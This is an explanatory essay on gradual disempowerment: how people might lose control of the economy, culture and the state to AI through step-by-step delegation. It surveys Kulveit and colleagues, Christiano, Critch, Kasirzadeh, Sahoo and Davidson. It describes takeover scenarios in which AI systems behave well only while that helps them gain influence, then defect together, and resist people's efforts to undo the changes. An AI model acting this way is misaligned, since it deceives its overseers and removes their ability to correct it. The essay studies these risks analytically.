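# Gradual Disempowerment: How Humanity Could Lose Control to AI Without a Decisive Moment

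## What gradual disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people hand the work of running their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) one function at a time, until they can no longer steer those societies or take control back. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and even if the AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this idea and applies it to the economy, culture and the state. These are societal systems, which are large structures that people take part in and that shape their lives.

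A country some decades into gradual disempowerment could still hold elections on schedule. A party might win one by promising to change how the state allots housing and benefits, and its ministers might then learn that AI systems run both services and that no official understands the systems well enough to change them without causing a breakdown. The directors of a large company might vote to overrule their AI adviser on strategy, then reverse the vote when the share price plunges because the adviser's plan was far better. Newspapers and video channels might still publish around the clock, but AI systems would write most of the material and select what each person sees, and their owners would have set them to maximise viewing time. The country could be richer than it has ever been. Its citizens would have lost control without a coup or any AI system disobeying an order, and it would be hard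 to identify the day it happened.

The description of helpless directors and officials comes from *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Its staff are very uncertain how likely any such scenario is. They add that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly.

### Does a catastrophe have to be sudden?

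Whether that country has suffered a catastrophe depends partly on definitions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to people. This follows the work of two philosophers. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included any outcome that would end intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, wrote of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and divided the possible outcomes into human extinction, a permanent loss of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form.

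None of this concerns speed, but Ord addresses it in a passage that Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. He takes a catastrophe to be a single event, rather than a set of events that are bad in total, and concludes that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh takes this to mean that an existential catastrophe must be abrupt, and Ord's contrast with a set of events supports her reading. On that reading, the imagined country has not suffered an existential catastrophe, since it only made a long series of reasonable decisions.

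Ord's statement can also be read in a weaker sense. He goes on to call the decisive moment the point where humanity failed, and a slow process can contain such a point even if nobody notices it pass. He knew that large dangers can be slow. In another passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he contrasts the sudden catastrophe of nuclear war with climate change, which he describes as gradual and continuous. The weaker reading would make his statement defensible, but "decisive" would lose most of its ordinary meaning, because the people living through the moment might not see that anything had been decided.

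Bostrom had already argued that an existential catastrophe need not be quick. Two of his four classes of existential risk are "bangs" and "whimpers". A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a whimper, an advanced successor to present civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things people value have disappeared or barely survive. In his main example, evolutionary competition favours whatever reproduces and spreads best, and over a long time it erodes everything else that people care about.

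Bostrom's whimpers show that an existential catastrophe can be slow, but they don't fully match gradual disempowerment. A whimper, as he defines it, begins after humanity has become "posthuman", whereas the people in the imagined country are ordinary humans. If they stay powerless and never develop further, their fate is closer to what he called a "crunch", in which human life continues but its potential is permanently thwarted. He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. But he thought the evolutionary whimper had a significant probability and called it a weighty concern for long-term strategy. His paper therefore presents slow catastrophe as a serious danger, but gives much less support for worrying about the kind in the imagined country.

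Kasirzadeh applied the contrast between fast and slow to AI by distinguishing decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk that one abrupt event, such as an AI takeover, causes an existential catastrophe. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms caused by AI add up and weaken society until it collapses beyond recovery. Some writers treat accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as one subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, describes accumulative risks as leading to gradual disempowerment, and contrasts them with rapid failures like the "flash crash" of 2010. In that crash, trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes before people restored order.

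Gradual disempowerment is the cumulative and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over society as AI takes over functions that people used to perform. A society could undergo it without a crash, as the imagined country does, even while its economy grows every year. In Kasirzadeh's account, harms instead accumulate until a triggering event causes an already fragile society to collapse, which people would notice.

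Gradual disempowerment also differs from the usual takeover story in its assumptions about AI alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want. Takeover stories normally begin when a system acquires goals that nobody intended and acts on them. 80,000 Hours present gradual disempowerment as a danger that could remain even if engineers prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" for how far an economy or a state gives people what they want. This broader usage can cause confusion, because an economy could serve people badly even if every AI system in it follows instructions.

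### The critical window

Much thinking about AI safety assumes that most of the risk falls within a limited period, often called crunch time and usually placed around the arrival of human-level AI.

Today's institutions can survive many AI failures because no AI system can overpower humanity. At some point developers may build one that can, and they will have had no chance to learn from mistakes with a system of that kind. Bostrom worried that the makers of the first superintelligent entity, an AI far beyond human ability, might give it the wrong goals, and that its intellectual advantage could then let it annihilate humankind. Trial and error is useless against such a mistake, and Ord makes the same point about existential risks in general, which he says "allow no second chances".

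The other part concerns how the window ends. If people come through it with powerful AI systems they can trust, those systems can help with whatever dangers remain. The staff of 80,000 Hours list this among the reasons for not worrying much about gradual disempowerment. In a 2019 talk, Ord similarly described humanity as passing along a narrow ledge towards "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low. But his dangerous period may last a few centuries, and it covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Shrinking it to a few years around one technology requires a further argument.

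Expecting very rapid change helps with that step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the last hundred years of change happen in the decade after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by the middle of 1929. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. If AI speeds up research on anything like that scale, whoever holds office at the time will face decisions that would otherwise be spread over several generations.

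Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book, distinguished state risks, which people need to address as fast as possible, from transition risks, which they need to manage as sustainably as possible. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk because the danger lasts as long as the weapons do. People who believe in a critical window treat AI mainly as a transition risk. Gradual disempowerment is more like a state risk, because people are exposed for as long as they keep delegating to AI, and they might well delegate most after everyone has relaxed.

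### Three dates

Three dates are worth distinguishing in any loss of control. Erosion begins when people's influence over some societal system starts to shrink. The point of no return is when people could no longer restore their influence even if they tried. Recognition is when a society starts treating the problem as a crisis that demands action.

In an AI takeover, people lose their influence, lose the means of regaining it, and learn of both losses within a short time, though the system may have prepared in secret beforehand.

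The benefits service of the imagined country shows how, in a slow loss of control, people could lose the ability to reverse course decades before they see a need to (the years here are invented). In year 0 the ministry lets an AI system decide claims, and officials check its work. By year 20 the officials who knew how to do the job have retired. The tax office, the courts and the banks have all built their own AI systems around the same data and rules, so no government could change one system without stopping the others and losing office. In year 40 a scandal sets off mass protests, and parliament declares an emergency. The country could have reversed course during the first twenty years, but it saw no need to until year 40.

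The order of the last two dates matters more than the total length. A society that recognises the problem in year 15 can still repair it, though with difficulty, but by year 25 it no longer can. The point of no return can also come before any visible harm. Bostrom warned that near-term choices may determine whether a whimper happens, even if it takes a very long time to unfold, and that the only feasible defence may be to prevent the chain of events from starting.

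The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a totalitarian takeover that AI has made possible and that looks permanent. She writes that people speaking shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could not know for sure that the regime would last. Observers of a slow loss of human control will be much less certain than observers of a takeover, and a government that waits for proof that the loss is irreversible will act too late to reverse it.

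"Gradual" therefore means that there is no single break, however long the process takes. If AI sped up social change tenfold, the forty years in the example would shrink to four. The dates could still fall in the same unfortunate order, with less time between them for anyone to notice.

### Whose power, and how much of it

In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose that household incomes double while the economy grows tenfold, with the rest of the growth going to activities that AI systems direct. Households can buy twice as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen to a fifth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms, for instance because AI-run businesses have bid up the price of land and energy beyond what they can afford.

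Absolute disempowerment would be hard to overlook, but relative disempowerment might be mistaken for success. Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the shift in power. They consider even relative disempowerment, if complete, an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose.

One objection listed by 80,000 Hours is that a disempowered future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Greaves gives this objection a theoretical basis by pointing out that, judged impartially, replacing humans with other beings need not be a catastrophe, as long as the future still contains many lives that go well. The disagreement is about values, so better forecasts would not settle it. Someone who thinks self-government matters for its own sake will see a comfortable, permanent guardianship as a disaster,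 while someone who cares only about how well lives go may not.

Most people could lose power in two ways. In power concentration, a small group of people gains control while everyone else loses it. Alternatively, no one gains it, as in the imagined country, where the directors have no more control than the voters. The two may look alike to people without power, but they require different remedies. A ruling group could reverse the arrangement but has strong reasons not to, whereas if all humans have lost influence, even the richest and best-connected people could not reverse it if they wanted to.

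Concentrated power can also be an existential risk. Bostrom considered a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so the whole future reflects the values of a few owners or designers. Ord described a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that stays in power indefinitely.

### Why permanence matters

In all of these cases, the loss counts as existential only if it is permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classed it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover.

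*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and no longer have any realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough to meet this definition, nor is delegation that people can revoke. People can keep their influence without supervising every action or understanding every component, but they must be able in practice to challenge important decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

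The Sienickis use two quantities to distinguish the conditions. *H*(*t*) is effective human agency at time *t*, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. They offer it as shorthand and don't propose a way to measure it. *Q* is the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. A country under emergency rule that will lapse in a year has a low *H* and a high *Q*. The reverse is more worrying, when people still get their way on most matters while the skills and institutions they would need to change course quietly disappear. Neither number is enough to establish that the point of no return has passed, which also requires an explanation of why every realistic route back has closed.

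This is a demanding standard, and the imagined country may not meet it. If its voters could pay for a ten-year programme to train new officials and run a second, simpler benefits system alongside the first, they are in serious trouble but have not suffered an existential catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report uses a looser standard. As quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), it defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A path that is unclear in one decade may become clear in the next, so the *Playbook* reserves the term "strict" loss of control for harm from which no future action could bring recovery.

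The condition of permanence makes gradual disempowerment harder to establish, but it gives no reason to leave it out of an estimate of total risk. Let *E* be an existential catastrophe of any kind and *C* a civilisation-scale disaster that AI has caused. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* and *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*).

The first term includes AI takeovers that devastate the world, and the second includes permanent disempowerment without such a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dropping the second term means assuming its probability is zero.

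## The argument that delegation to AI erodes human control

Permanent disempowerment without a prior disaster may have a probability above zero and still be very unlikely. Anyone who thinks it deserves attention needs an account of how it would happen, and Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest one. They state it as six claims, which amount to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Societal systems such as the economy and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
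2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. Explicit control is influence that people exert on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit control is influence that people have because a societal system cannot run without their work, taxes, service or attention.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
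4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the others.
6. If the systems drift together, people will therefore probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on implicit control, the influence people have because governments and companies need them. If leaders respect elections largely because they need the people who vote, automation would remove their reason for doing so, even if elections continued. A society could automate almost everything and stay in charge if laws, elections and customs were enough to keep governments and companies serving people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the need for people matters more than the formal rules. They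 remark that implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They may be right, but without such a society for comparison, nobody has measured how much implicit control contributes.

The argument also depends heavily on two other steps. The premise about dependence is conditional, so the argument needs a reason to expect that companies and governments will replace people in nearly every role, not just some. The conclusion also requires the systems to fail together, since a state that still answered to its citizens could repair a failing economy. The premise about bad incentives matters less. Bad incentives make the drift faster, but the conclusion could hold without them.

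### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how well an economy can serve people without anyone intending it to. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee on almost any street because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by getting it there, and she can pay for it because she earns money too. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing, and their purchases determine most of what companies produce.

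If AI replaces human labour, income stops going mainly to workers. Total pay is total output multiplied by labour's share of it. If that share falls from 60% to 6% while output grows tenfold, total pay stays the same. Workers can buy as much as before, but they suffer relative disempowerment, because their share is a tenth of what it was and companies will mostly cater to whoever receives the rest. If output only doubles while labour's share falls to 6%, total pay drops by 80%, and people with no other income may face absolute disempowerment. People could also live on company shares or state benefits, though writers on the subject disagree about whether owning capital would preserve anyone's influence.

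Labour's share of income has survived a century of new machines because those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or washing clothes, and workers moved on to tasks that machines could not do. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect AI to do both, which would leave workers with no tasks to move to. Until AI can do nearly all cognitive work, the long stability of labour's share is evidence against their view, because it shows how well the economy has absorbed past shocks.

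Wages might also be a poor warning sign. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Someone watching wages during the rise would conclude that AI was good for labour. Wages rise at first because some tasks still require people, and cheap automation of everything else makes those people more productive, so employers compete for them. Once too few such tasks remain, those workers have to compete with machines, and wages collapse.

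Competition pushes companies to delegate. Suppose two freight firms use the same AI system to set prices and routes. Managers at one firm review every decision, so customers wait a day for a quote, while the other firm answers in seconds. The careful firm will lose business even if its managers occasionally catch a mistake. Companies also have other reasons to delegate. Copying an AI system requires computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers must also observe minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions for workers, while software has few equivalent costs.

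Students also avoid professions that they expect AI to take over, and employers stop training people for them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. It could also make delegation harder to reverse, because a country that wanted to return some work to people might find that nobody had learned to do it.

These pressures are weaker where an organization loses little by being slow. A public hospital or a company without serious rivals can take the time to have people check decisions, and a law that requires every firm to do so removes the advantage of skipping the checks. The economic part of the argument therefore depends partly on whether the state can impose such laws.

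### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, practices and beliefs that compete to spread. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps the people who use it. Harmful ideas spread too, sometimes by exploiting human weaknesses, but an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. The need for human hosts has so far limited how harmful ideas could become, but only loosely, since ideologies that drove people to genocide still spread.

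AI systems now help to write, select and summarise what people read and watch. If they come to do most of this work, and eventually make up much of the audience, an idea could spread because AI systems can easily process it and pass it on, however much it harmed people. AI would also speed up the search for material that people cannot resist. Societies took decades to learn to cope with spam, online radicalisation and addictive video games, and they would have less time to adjust to new problems of this kind.

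Kulveit and colleagues' main real example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, would slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But much of Sydney's spread still depended on people who found it fascinating, and companies could still stop it. They now usually adjust their products to keep the persona from appearing.

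A milder loss might look like the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could similarly flourish while losing influence.

Erosion of human control would be especially hard to judge in culture, because culture shapes what people want. Someone who grew up with AI companions might prefer them to human friends and see no loss. An outsider who called this a failure would be judging by standards the person did not share.

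### The state

People have had power over governments because governments have needed them. A state that needs skilled workers has reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a willing army has reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials may apply a harsh rule leniently, and an antagonised army may stand aside while others overthrow the government.

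Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken each of these checks. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, the state can fund itself by taxing the companies that run them, much as some states already rely on oil revenue. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government detect unrest early and suppress it without relying on the loyalty of many soldiers. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, which might become so complicated that citizens could not use them without AI help.

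States have strong reasons to adopt such systems. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that does not. AI administrators may be cheaper and more consistent than human ones, and they are less likely to take bribes, build a following or resign on principle. Success at AI alignment can make the problem worse, because the risk that soldiers will refuse an order limits what a government can do, and machines that reliably obey remove that limit. Developers could build military systems that refuse unlawful orders, but a government that intends to give such orders will look for another supplier.

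A government that could safely ignore its citizens would not necessarily do so. Pensioners are a difficult case for the argument because they do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet politicians in rich democracies court them for their votes. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and under institutions that those workers sustain. The two sides disagree about whether democratic rules can last once the people they protect have no other leverage.

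### A repair that moves the problem

States regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy system corrects a failing one in this way, the burden can shift onto the healthy system and leave it more vulnerable. Their main example is a state that pays its citizens an income out of AI profits. The figures below are invented and set a country's output before automation at 100.

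| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Taxes from workers | 24 | 3 |
| Taxes from companies | 6 | 117 |
| Income that the state pays to citizens | 0 | 75 |
| What households have left to spend | 36 | 87 |

This policy works economically. Wages have fallen by three quarters, but households have more than twice as much to spend, and companies still have reason to make what households want. But the state now depends much less on its workers. If they all stopped paying tax, it would lose 2.5% of its revenue, compared with 80% before automation. A government could therefore halve the payments, saving 37.5, and lose little revenue even if every worker refused to pay tax in protest.

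Households would have little leverage as customers, because most of their spending money would come from the state. If the government spent that money on weapons or data centres instead, total demand would stay the same, so companies as a whole would not suffer from households having less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that citizens would lose their economic influence over the state and that the state would gain economic influence over them.

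Citizens would still have their votes, so more now depends on elections. The AI companies supply nearly all of the state's revenue. They can use this leverage to lobby for weaker oversight, and can spend some of their profits on persuading voters. The tobacco industry did both for decades with far less money. If the government responds by regulating AI-made media, it gains power over what voters hear. If voters respond by demanding more direct democracy, policy becomes more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as mutual reinforcement, in which the systems can weaken one another and trying to protect one may increase the strain on another.

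*Position* (2026), which recommends a "token tax" on AI, accepts that a state funded by taxes on AI capital loses its incentive to look after citizens. It concludes that governments must pass the tax before that incentive disappears. An early law would give citizens a legal claim to the money, but a later government that no longer needed those citizens could repeal the law.

Links between societal systems can also spread improvements. A court can stop a company from misleading voters, and those voters can then elect a government that strengthens the courts. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the links are neutral, but they expect mostly damage because the same incentives to adopt AI act on every system at once. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has no central authority that could lose control in a single failure, and it has been resilient because its many parts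 fail in different ways. It loses control gradually, through many local decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible. If ministries, banks and newspapers all come to rely on a few similar AI models, their failures will be more alike, and fewer healthy institutions will remain to repair the others.

### Related accounts and how they end

Several writers described a slow loss of control before Kulveit and colleagues did, but they proposed different mechanisms and outcomes. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. An AI system that learns by trial and error will use whichever method improves the figure most easily. Similarly, companies that use AI to raise profits may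 end up manipulating their customers, and legislators may end up passing laws that only appear to solve problems.

For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the systems grow more complex, AI takes over choosing the measures as well, and it does this task by pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time and the systems would be pursuing the appearance of prosperity, which is easy to measure. Society's course would gradually stop depending on what humans intend.

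There is some reason to doubt this. When the mathematician George Dantzig had an early computer plan his diet, it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He noticed the mistake at once, and after several more attempts he gave up on the method. People have often tried new ways of optimising things and dropped those that gave silly answers. Christiano's story requires much subtler errors, in systems that act before anyone has checked their plans.

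The second half of his post describes a failure that ends suddenly. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that helps them gain it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them could fail or defect together, after people had become too dependent on them to recover. Both halves assume that developers have failed to make AI systems do what people intend.

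In the comments under his post, Christiano said that the slow part of his scenario might seem quite brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or so before an outright robot takeover. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that any in-between state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve alignment and undo the manipulation, whereas people who had lost that ability would soon lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, most of Christiano's slow failure would fall inside the critical window. His objection has less force against Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account the AI systems may already do what each user wants. The problem they describe is competition between users, which better-aligned AI does not stop.

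*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" driven by competition. Software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than humans can. People receive generous severance payments and very cheap goods, so courts find no harm to consumers. Company directors can no longer tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The web then uses up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, and humanity dies out.

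Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate management first; in another, they start with engineering; in a third, banks and regulators keep up for longer. A fast version takes about two years. He compares the underlying process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps heading there even if one member wanders off, so stopping a single company would change little. But Critch wrote every version and gave them all the same ending, so they illustrate the claim that the outcome is robust without testing it. The closed loop is the step that most needs support, since most spending in today's economy still comes from households.

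Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story as part of a classification of large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. In five of their six types, someone identifiable created the system. The creators may have expected it to have little effect or to do good, ignored harm they foresaw, or built it as a weapon for criminals or a state. The production web belongs to the remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", in which nobody is clearly accountable, so laws that depend on finding a culprit will be of little use against it. In this version, the web changes from helpful to harmful so gradually that the characters can hardly perceive the turning point. The ending is less certain than in Critch's version. At best, people manage to shut the web down but suffer decades of hardship as a result.

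In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply go back. By that stage, almost everyone doing anything would be an AI system, and those systems would not want people to undo the changes. The same reason would apply to the production web.

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040, in a world that has become fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it properly. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down the financial markets,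 riots spread, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Earlier harms matter in this scenario because they use up society's capacity to recover. In a country with trusted institutions and sound finances, the same cyberattack might do severe but temporary damage. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most of those economies recovered, so it does little to support the claim that a collapse would be irreversible.

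In her scenario, basic income fails and people become poor and angry. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose their influence even if basic income succeeded. Their scenario also doesn't require the triggering event and collapse that hers does.

| Account | What drives the loss | How it ends | Does it need a sudden event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Societal systems stop needing people | People permanently lose influence, possibly while prosperous | No |
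| Christiano, slow version | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure | Society's course no longer follows human intentions | No |
| Christiano, sudden version | AI systems seek influence for themselves | Many automated systems fail or defect together | Usually |
| Critch | Automated companies compete and trade with one another | Resources that people need run out and humanity dies out | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Many harms from AI weaken society | Civilisation collapses beyond recovery | Yes |

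### Emergencies that hide slow erosion

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, bases an account of disempowerment on policy myopia, the tendency to prioritize visible crises over structural risks that few people can see. Even an alert and hard-working government can overlook a slow problem because it is busy with urgent ones.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry faces a flood one year, a bank failure the next and a cyberattack the year after. AI systems that select news for its emotional pull keep each crisis in front of the public, so ministers move money and staff from long-term planning to emergency response. Planners whose work is constantly interrupted leave. Human deliberation looks slow beside the AI systems, which take over more of the routine decisions. Eventually nobody in the ministry can design an alternative to them. Sahoo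 adds that the AI systems would keep applying the values of the time they were built, even after public morality had changed.

Sahoo expresses the loss of skill as an equation:

*C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − *δD*(*t*) − *αU*(*t*)).

Here *C* is people's capacity to challenge and change what the AI systems decide, *D* is the share of decisions that people have delegated, and *U* is 1 in a year when they don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. If people delegate everything and never use their capacity, it falls by 17% a year, and about 6% of it remains after 15 years. With these rates, Sahoo's model reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. It takes 8 to 12 years with faster decay and 40 to 50 with slower decay.

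Sahoo's equation assumes the decline it is used to demonstrate. The term in brackets can never be greater than 1, so people in the model can never regain capacity. Sahoo nonetheless treats the fact that every version reaches a point of no return as a sign of robustness. The rates are also poorly supported. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

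The historical evidence is no stronger. Sahoo reports that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. But Sahoo chose which programmes counted as prevention, and describes the 2024 figure as about 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right because federal spending runs to trillions of dollars. Even if the fall is real, nearly all of it happened before governments had capable AI, so it could show only that emergencies crowd out prevention with or without AI.

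The years in this model therefore deserve no weight. The underlying idea is more plausible, and it conflicts with a common hope that some crisis will alert people to the danger in time. Constant crises keep everyone distracted in Sahoo's scenario, whereas in Kasirzadeh's a crisis finally reveals how fragile society has become.

### What an argument of this kind can establish

Kulveit and colleagues published their argument as a position paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. They offer a mechanism, with examples to make each part plausible, but do not estimate its probability. A mechanism is enough to refute the general claim that people must stay in control as long as each AI system follows instructions. Anyone who still believes that claim has to explain what would stop companies and governments from needing people less, or why it would not matter if they did.

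Delegation alone does not show that permanent disempowerment is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to it into four steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their influence shrinks, they lose every realistic way of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step requires its own evidence, and delegation is evidence only for the first. Small doubts about the steps also add up. If each step had an 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have only a 41% chance.

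Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh on sociological grounds, because their feedback loops only ever make things worse. In real societies, people notice what a technology is doing to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose out because of it, with outcomes that cannot be predicted from a smooth trend.

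Kulveit and colleagues allow for resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it or automated security forces to contain it. Jedlička's older examples partly support them, since he concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Revolts make a quiet transition less likely, but they may not change the outcome.

His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", yet the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways. If one large region kept people in important roles and prospered, others could copy it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such a region would fall behind, and that its rivals would then set the terms. Whether they are right depends on how much a country loses by automating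 more slowly, which is an empirical question.

The same differences may eventually make it possible to test the premise about implicit control. If a country came to need little human labour and its government remained as responsive to voters as before, elections and laws would have proved more robust than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If responsiveness fell as the state's dependence on workers fell, and more slowly in countries that automated later, that would be evidence for their argument, and people elsewhere might still have time to act on it.

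## Whether everyone could lose power if AI systems do as they are told

If a government stopped listening to its citizens, some people would still run it, and some would still own the companies that supplied it. They would have strong reasons to keep their power, and AI systems that did as they were told would help them keep it. So it is not obvious how everyone could lose power unless the AI systems disobeyed.

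Tom Davidson makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of their story either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He can imagine coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment, but he guesses that these are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no calculation for this estimate, and he calls his post rough notes after a couple of days with the paper.

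Davidson still sees a danger, because he accepts that power could drift to a few owners, executives and officials without any of them plotting to seize it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gave a similar warning in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. *Extreme power concentration* also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and predicts that it will disempower many people. Davidson and his critics disagree about whether the few who gain power would eventually lose it too.

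### What "aligned" has to mean

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks everyone could lose power to AI systems that are aligned in the sense that they do what their developer wants and handle conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that alignment would prevent the problem if it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

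A bank's AI system might lobby against a banking law because the bank told it to raise profits. It would be doing what its owner wants, but humanity as a whole might well object. Davidson answered that even if alignment only means serving the developer, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so the two disagree about more than the definition of "alignment".

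### Why wages could collapse

Neither side expects people to keep their influence by earning wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model in more detail than Kulveit and colleagues how wages could rise and then collapse on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, meaning how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. At any time, machines can perform every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can perform the rest. That level rises as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

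Let *Φ* be the share of tasks that machines can perform, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

*Φ* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

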